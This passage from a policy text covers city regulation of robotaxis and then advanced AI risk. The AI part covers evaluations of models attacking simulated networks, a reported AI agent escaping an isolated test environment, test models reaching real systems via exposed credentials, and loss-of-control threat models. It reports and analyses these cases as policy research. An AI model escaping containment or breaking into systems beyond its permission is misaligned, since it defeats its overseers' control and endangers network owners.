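City planners wanted road charges long before robotaxis existed, but charging existing drivers is unpopular. A new driverless fleet can open a policy window because it has no established users to object and creates a public problem that needs a rule. *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism*, from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), whose members are North American cities, collects proposals for such a window. Its second edition (2019) recommends low speeds, priority for public transport, charges for road use, shared data, and kerbs that serve different users at different times of day.

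The kerb is a good place to start because cities usually control it. A robotaxi needs space to stop for a minute rather than park all day. The city could turn a few parking spaces in each street into bays for taxis, deliveries and disabled passengers, and charge commercial users for each stop. The charges would be simple to calculate for cars that already record where they stop.

Data should come before most other measures, since nobody can charge for empty driving without knowing which cars are empty. In Jang's sample of federal crash files, the operators' written accounts never mentioned the trigger for reporting in 7.5 per cent of crashes with a recorded injury and 17.9 per cent of crashes with an airbag deployment. IIHS's researchers think that reading such accounts one by one will become impossible as fleets grow. A city or a national regulator should instead require a standard monthly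 file with the distance driven with and without passengers, the number of stops that blocked traffic, and every contact with a person. Totals by district and hour would be enough to set a charge, and would meet most of the objection operators will raise, that detailed trip records reveal trade secrets and passengers' movements.

A permit can also require a service that people need. Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at Transport for London, complained that discussion usually starts with whether the cars are safe: "We therefore move away from the question of whether they are useful." GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* reports his example of Oslo, where self-driving vehicles carry the colours of the public transport body Ruter and run as part of its network. A permit could require a minimum share of wheelchair-accessible cars, or trips to stations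 from suburbs with few buses. When Apollo Go returned to Wuhan, users in one reopened suburb waited a long time without getting a car, which shows why the suburban condition is worth including.

Freed street space is the largest potential benefit and the easiest to lose. The Lisbon study estimated that on-street parking took up about 20 per cent of the space between the kerbs, equal to some 210 football pitches. If a city leaves that space open as people give up their cars, more traffic will probably fill it. To prevent this, the city has to build bus lanes, cycle tracks or rows of trees in the same year that it removes the parking.

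In its 2018 report, the London Assembly listed Uber's rapid growth and the arrival of oBike, whose rental bicycles users could leave anywhere, as cases where London had recently failed to prepare. The British government intends to bring the full Automated Vehicles Act into force in the second half of 2027, which gives London another chance. The Assembly has asked the government to use those rules to give TfL the power to issue permits and limit fleets. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports a poll of 1,053 Londoners in which 42 per cent opposed the cars and 29 per cent supported them, which suggests some public support for limits.

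### Who decides in California, London and Wuhan

| | California | London | Wuhan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who permits the service | Two state agencies | A national agency | City authorities, under national policy |
| What the city can refuse | Very little | Its consent to each taxi-like service | Access to its roads |
| What the city can charge | Only what state law allows | A daily charge to enter the centre | Not tested |
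| Position in late 2026 | Driverless, but not on freeways | Paid rides with a licensed driver | Driverless again in some suburbs |

In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. The city had no power to call a public vote on robotaxis itself. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes how San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder had to ask state lawmakers to let residents vote after a Waymo car killed a cat in the city in 2025.

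State control can work well for safety. The DMV banned Waymo from the freeways six days after the first November incident, and it demanded evidence before the cars can return. But its order concerned hazards, and no comparable order limits how far the cars drive empty. San Francisco taxes fares from ride-hailing and driverless cars, at a lower rate for shared trips, but it needed a state law before its voters could approve the tax in 2019. The tax also doesn't cover empty driving, since an empty car earns no fare.

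Britain gives cities a stronger but awkward veto. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants the permits on behalf of the national government, but under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). The law treats TfL as having consented if it doesn't reply within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons.

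TfL can only say yes or no to the application as it stands. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), therefore advises authorities to ask for changes in informal talks before the six weeks begin. It lists matters they may consider, such as local transport policy, the number of vehicles and "empty cruising", and leaves vehicle safety to national agencies. A city that has published its conditions can bargain hard at this stage, because its refusal ends the application. By October 2026 TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide, but had given no date for it.

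London's first service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles rather than under these permits. Each car must therefore have a licensed driver who is legally responsible. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) notes that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. The service started with 12 cars, on an app that 45,000 other licensed drivers use.

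TfL's best tool may be its existing power to charge for driving in central London, which needs no new legislation. Since January 2026, the Congestion Charge has been £18 a day before discounts. But a robotaxi that drives 300 km in a day would pay only about 6 pence per km, while somebody who drives 10 km to see a doctor would pay £1.80 per km. A daily charge suits cars that make one or two trips, so TfL would have to charge by distance or time to affect a fleet.

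Wuhan's traffic police and transport bureau dealt with the March stoppage directly. Apollo Go suspended all its cars in the city the next day, and the bureau investigated and told the company to correct the problems. The national government then froze new permits across China, which shows that it holds the final authority. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, describes how another company, Momenta, received a test licence in Shenzhen after the freeze eased. In August Apollo Go's cars returned to outer districts but not to the crowded centre, which was a sensible way to stage their release. The bureau had promised to publish its conclusions, but five months after the stoppage residents still had no full explanation.

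### Overriding the city, and the cost of waiting

Some governments leave cities with even less power. Texas, for example, has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. Companies argue that a car cannot obey different rules in every town, and they are right about vehicle design. Few cities could test driving software, and some would use the attempt to protect local taxi firms. Neither argument applies to kerbs, congestion or the price of road space, because those problems are largely confined to the city's own roads. It would be reasonable for the national or state government to decide whether a car is safe, and for the city to decide how many may use its streets and at what price.

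London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has raised the possibility of capping the number of cars. A cap is quick to introduce and easy to check, but it doesn't limit kilometres, so an operator could respond by driving each car further. It also makes permits valuable, which gives companies that already hold them a reason to keep others out. A cap makes sense for the first few years, while a city prepares a charge.

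Delaying driverless cars also harms people, though nobody can identify them. The head of an association of American state road safety officials, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills many thousands. The 5,000 robotaxis in the earlier example would drive about 340 million miles a year and carry passengers for 204 million of them. Human drivers would have about 829 police-reported crashes over those 204 million miles, and the robotaxis about 435 over the full 340 million. If all the passengers would otherwise have driven, a six-month delay would mean roughly 200 more crashes.

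That estimate uses Waymo's record in four American cities, and IIHS limits its conclusions to the cars it studied. A company without such a record has not earned the same presumption, and the Assembly reasonably doubts that results from Phoenix will hold on London's streets. Not every delay is the regulator's fault, either. When London missed the government's spring 2026 target, anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had refused to produce the necessary guidelines. *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) found that the limits of the technology and arguments within TfL and City Hall had also played a part.

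A road charge doesn't have to delay anything, because a city can write it into the rules before the first car arrives. A fleet of 12 cars, driving as in the example, would make 1,440 empty km a day and pay €288. No company would abandon a city over that sum, and few would pay lobbyists to fight it. By the time the fleet had grown to 5,000 cars and the bill to €120,000 a day, the operators would have planned their business around the charge. A city that waited until then to introduce the charge would face companies with much to lose and passengers used to lower fares.

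## Advanced AI, a technology whose colour is disputed

"AI" can mean the software that steers a robotaxi or a language model that can break into a company's network. The dispute about AI's colour is mostly about general-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) that might follow them.

### One ball or many?

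Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes AI as a series of capabilities that people can use for good or harm. (Dean Ball works for OpenAI but was giving his own views.) He says AI can now find serious software flaws, and he expects another such capability soon. He says each will start an urgent project to put it to good use before somebody uses it for harm. On this view, an assessor should label each capability separately.

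AI is difficult to classify because its useful and harmful capabilities arrive together. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that skill at cyber attacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. In Bostrom's modified urn, elastic bands tie some balls together, so drawing one tends to pull out others. Many of AI's capabilities are linked in this way.

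AI is harder to restrict than mirror life because AI companies sell the same general skill that makes their models dangerous, whereas researchers could give up mirror bacteria and keep mirror molecules. Companies can partly separate good uses from bad ones by training a model to refuse harmful requests, but that separation is weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It therefore makes sense to label each capability separately, but to decide how to govern a general model by considering all of its capabilities together.

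### Misuse, races, diffuse harm and accidents

Advanced AI raises all four of Bostrom's questions about how a technology could devastate civilisation.

For type 1, in which a few people can cause mass destruction, AI mainly changes the share of people who have the means. In the earlier estimate, raising that share from 1 to 10 per cent increased the number both willing and able to act from 80 to 800. Biology is the greatest worry, because one release of a pathogen could kill far more people than one hacked network. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in June 2025 the company's models were approaching its "high" threshold for biology. But a would-be attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

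Company safeguards may protect people for only a short time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber attacks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will match the jumps in the best models' abilities since then.

Type 2a, where powerful actors have an incentive to take the risk, fits the race between companies and between states. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent escaped an isolated test environment and that OpenAI responded in September by suspending work on its strongest models. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". A government that held back alone could fear consequences worse than lost sales. AI might also upset the balance between existing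 weapons, for instance by making missile submarines easier to find.

For AI to be a type 2b black ball, many small harms would have to add up to devastation. Nielsen cites misinformation and racial bias as harms that AI companies already impose on other people, but these look grey. A darker possibility is that firms and governments each save a little money by leaving one more decision to AI, until people can't take the decisions back. A permanent loss of control could count as devastation even if nobody died, but there is little evidence about how likely it is to happen this way.

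Accidental loss of control resembles type 0, and there have been small examples. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. But Bostrom counts a case as type 0 only if the developers would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. OpenAI's leaders say they want shared limits so that cautious companies aren't left behind. If they mean it, the danger is closer to type 2a, except that the harm is uncertain, as it was before the first atomic test.

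| Capability | Main type | Protection in 2026 | Provisional label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and using software flaws | 1 | Model safeguards, repairs to software | Dark grey |
| Helping somebody make a pathogen | 1 | Model safeguards, scarce skills and materials | Suspected black |
| Cheap persuasion and automated decisions | 2b | Ordinary law, competition | Grey |
| Acting beyond human control | 2a, partly 0 | Companies' own tests and pauses | Suspected black |
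| Speeding up medical research | None directly | Drug trials | White, but tied to the rest |

"Suspected black" means here what it means for mirror life: the worst case would pass the threshold for devastation, but its probability is unknown.

### Cyber attacks in 2026

Cyber capability is the best documented of these, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and, according to AISI, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

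AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 attempts for the newer model. The quickest took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have no more than about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding all 12 times.

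The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The result measures what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, which ordinary customers have not done.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63 per cent on easy tasks and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category.

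Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Only eight months separated the first success on the weak network from reliable success on the strong one. If the people who build the tests can't predict the next result, any label for this capability should be reviewed within months.

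Real attacks have grown more slowly than the test results might suggest. As of September 2026, officials had seen software makers issue record numbers of fixes, but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

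That fits the agency's general view in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing what they want. But NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and the NCSC doesn't conclude that the harm will stay small.

Known software flaws have multiplied too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The number of known flaws is a poor guide to the harm, because criminals may never use some flaws but exploit others many times.

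Dark grey still seems right. An attack that stopped a country's payments for a month would be a disaster, but people could restore the systems long before the losses reached Bostrom's economic threshold. An attack on something that most of the world's farms or power stations share would come closer to that threshold, for the reasons Manheim gives in discussing fragile systems.

### Whether a head start helped the defenders

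An AI model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. OpenAI says that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do, and Anthropic's Glasswing project gives selected defenders early access to its models for this purpose. If this works, a dangerous capability will prompt people to repair software they have neglected for decades.

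Defenders have made progress. Martin quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Ball describes a group of disclosures, which some people call "Black October", of serious flaws that AI had found in the basic infrastructure of the internet. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of the most advanced models in the government's own defences.

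Finding new flaws before attackers do may not be enough, though. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn exploited known weaknesses in organisations that had neglected basic security, so a better search for unknown flaws would probably not have stopped them.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's server, whereas a hospital that lets an agent rewrite its software may harm patients. A software fix also protects users only once they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw is.

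Early access probably helps most where defenders already have the staff to fix the flaws they find. For volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program, a list of 50 new flaws is mainly a burden. Paying those volunteers, or including a tested fix with each report, would probably improve security more than a model that finds flaws faster.

### The case for a black ball

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is among those who take the worst outcomes seriously. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he argued that computers able to learn as people do would surpass people, partly because computers can share what they learn quickly. Even if someone learns to build such systems safely, others might build unsafe ones by mistake or on purpose. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading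 AI companies.

Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the research on making AI do what people intend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports his personal estimate that the risk of human extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent. He judges current models low-risk, so his worry is about their successors. The estimate is one expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but he has less reason than most to exaggerate the dangers of his employer's product.

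People who expect manageable harm usually question how quickly AI will change the world outside the laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as organisations change, taking decades, as electricity did. They say society would therefore have time to adapt, and should put resilience ahead of restricting access to the technology. The slow growth of real cyber attacks up to the autumn of 2026 and the NCSC's message that ordinary security measures still work are some evidence for this view.

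Their argument is weaker where one bad actor or one accident is enough to cause a catastrophe. A business may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal with no rules to follow can start using it within a week. Nielsen thinks much of the disagreement about AI comes down to whether the world is vulnerable or friendly, meaning whether simple recipes for enormous destruction exist. People who doubt that such recipes exist will worry less about a machine that could find one. An obedient model could give such a recipe to a murderer, so keeping AI obedient would not settle its colour.

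### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), who devised the urn metaphor, considers the harm of not developing a technology. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today can expect another 40 years on average. If it reduced everybody's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

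(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. With only 20 extra years to gain, so that people could expect 60, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

A technology with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone is about as black as a ball can be, yet developing it is the better choice under this model, because the model counts only the length of existing people's lives and compares only two options. The preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the analysis leaves out important factors, including the effect on future generations, that anyone would need to consider before deciding what is best overall.

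Bostrom's more realistic models include the option of delaying launch, which gives researchers time to make AI safer while people go on dying. In these models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. If safety progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, so the best choice in the models is to launch early, unless the risk is so high that it is better never to launch.

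Assuming a constant death rate overstates the deaths during a short pause by a factor of about three. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year. A one-year pause is then worthwhile only if it cuts a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to below about 18 per cent. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to 19.4 per cent.

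He also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. But a system with a 10 per cent risk is 18 times as likely to pass as one with a 95 per cent risk. Such tests could therefore identify a terrible system, but they couldn't show that a system was safe enough.

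In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does recommend brief pauses, but warns that badly run ones could do more harm than good. The paper's most useful contribution to classification may be its argument that not developing AI also leads to deaths.

The earlier decision rule can be applied to Hubinger's estimate and Bostrom's figures. A 10 per cent chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 830 million lives, and a restriction that prevented a fifth of that loss would save 166 million lives on average. If AI would otherwise end all deaths at once, a delay of about 2.7 years would lead to as many deaths as the restriction prevented. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the restriction would be worthwhile for up to 27 years. People who agree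 about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different benefits from AI.

### How soon

Forecasts for AI cover different spans of time, partly because they concern different things. Martin reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, adding: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC's warning about infrastructure extends two years ahead, and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. Bostrom models waits of 0, 5, 10 and 20 years before the most advanced AI becomes available, without settling on one.

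A predicted date for superintelligence is a poor guide to when a particular capability will need controls, because AI can be dangerous without outperforming people at everything. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra could already break into Zero Energy in 2026.

Long-range technology forecasts have often been wrong about dates. A government can allow for this by preparing measures early if they would cost little should the technology arrive late, such as a law that takes effect only when a model passes a specified test.

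### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

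They suggest perplexity as the measure, following OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. Pachocki wants each company to promise not to go below a common limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough.

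Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for a measure of intelligence. He quotes someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone. Companies keep learning to do more with the same computing power, and perplexity reflects at least some of that progress.

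Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three objections to a limit based on this one. The measure misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which companies greatly improve their models. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

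Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of capabilities still rose 52 per cent as fast as scores for the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, progress that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years under a cap, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years given the uncertainty in the estimate. Companies would also put more effort into whatever the cap left free, which would shorten the delay.

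A limit that slows AI by half might still be worth having, but it should be combined with direct tests for dangerous skills, because a company could keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still train it to attack networks.

OpenAI already sets such a threshold for its own models. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August it said it could not rule this out for Astra, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It later released Astra to the public with safeguards. The threshold required the company to add protection, but the company itself decided when that protection was good enough.

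### What the proposals bind anyone to

Two other initiatives in November involved governments. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

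| Initiative | Who has agreed | What it asks of them | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | No group of companies yet | Show safeguards before passing each limit | The first limit, an inspector, a penalty |
| Kaplan's reply | Anthropic, as an offer | Share data and work on common measures | An agreed measure |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits |
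| Guterres's framework | No countries yet | Agree on a framework within a year, with independent oversight | The framework itself |

The Paris Call is the only one of these that a group of governments and companies has signed, but the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to test. Its promise to share alerts may be more useful, because policy windows tend to open after several similar events, and officials can't count incidents that companies don't disclose. A stronger version would define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it.

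OpenAI's position in 2026 is somewhat like DuPont's in 1986, when DuPont came to support a limit that would also bind its competitors. Reformers can use a company's interest in such limits, but they should check which companies a particular measure favours. For example, a cap on perplexity would least hinder a company that is good at the later stage of training.

The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that AI lacks. CFC makers had substitutes to sell, and its ban on trade with outsiders gave every country a reason to join. Nobody has a substitute for general intelligence that customers would accept. Access to advanced chips or large markets might give outsiders a similar reason to join an AI agreement, but the United States and China would have to want such an agreement. As with the Baruch Plan, each might fear that the other would keep building advanced AI in secret.

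Countries could sensibly use the present alarm to agree on small measures that inspectors can check, such as incident reports, outside tests before release, and a stated test result that triggers a pause. They could do this within Guterres's year, and a later treaty could build on these measures.

### More draws from the urn

AI also affects every other ball, because people use it to invent things. OpenAI says AI is already accelerating scientific discovery. Linux maintainers fixed a thousand flaws in a month, which shows what a faster pace can look like in one field.

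In the earlier example of Laplace's rule, if AI raised the number of draws in the next decade from 100 to 1,000, the chance of at least one black ball in that decade would rise from 9 to 50 per cent, even though no single draw would be more dangerous. Nobody can count the draws, so only the direction of the change is reliable. Parliaments and treaty negotiators would also have a tenth of the time for each invention, unless AI sped up their work too.

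Advanced AI would also speed up protective inventions. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war and advise on the consequences of major decisions. But he also thinks AI just short of that level could spread the ability to make bioweapons and raise the stakes between states, and that any sharp change in death rates at that point would more likely be an increase. The case for speeding up protective uses first is that the order in which AI's uses arrive matters.

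AI might also help people judge a ball's colour before they draw it. In the earlier screening example, only 1.8 per cent of flags were correct. If AI cut the share of harmless technologies that are flagged from 5 to 0.5 per cent, about 15 per cent of flags would be correct, and there would be few enough for a government to examine them all closely.

Nobody has shown that AI can foresee what might go wrong with a new technology. In the British CRANE exercise, the most valuable insights still came from people. Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts from before 1925, describing leaded petrol to it and asking what might go wrong. They would also need to describe harmless inventions from the same years, to see how often the model raised false alarms.

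A model that passed this test would need careful handling, because its ability to recognise a black ball could also help someone look for one. Its owners would have good reason to give it first to people who can build defences. Those people, like the volunteers who maintain software, would need money and staff to act on its warnings.
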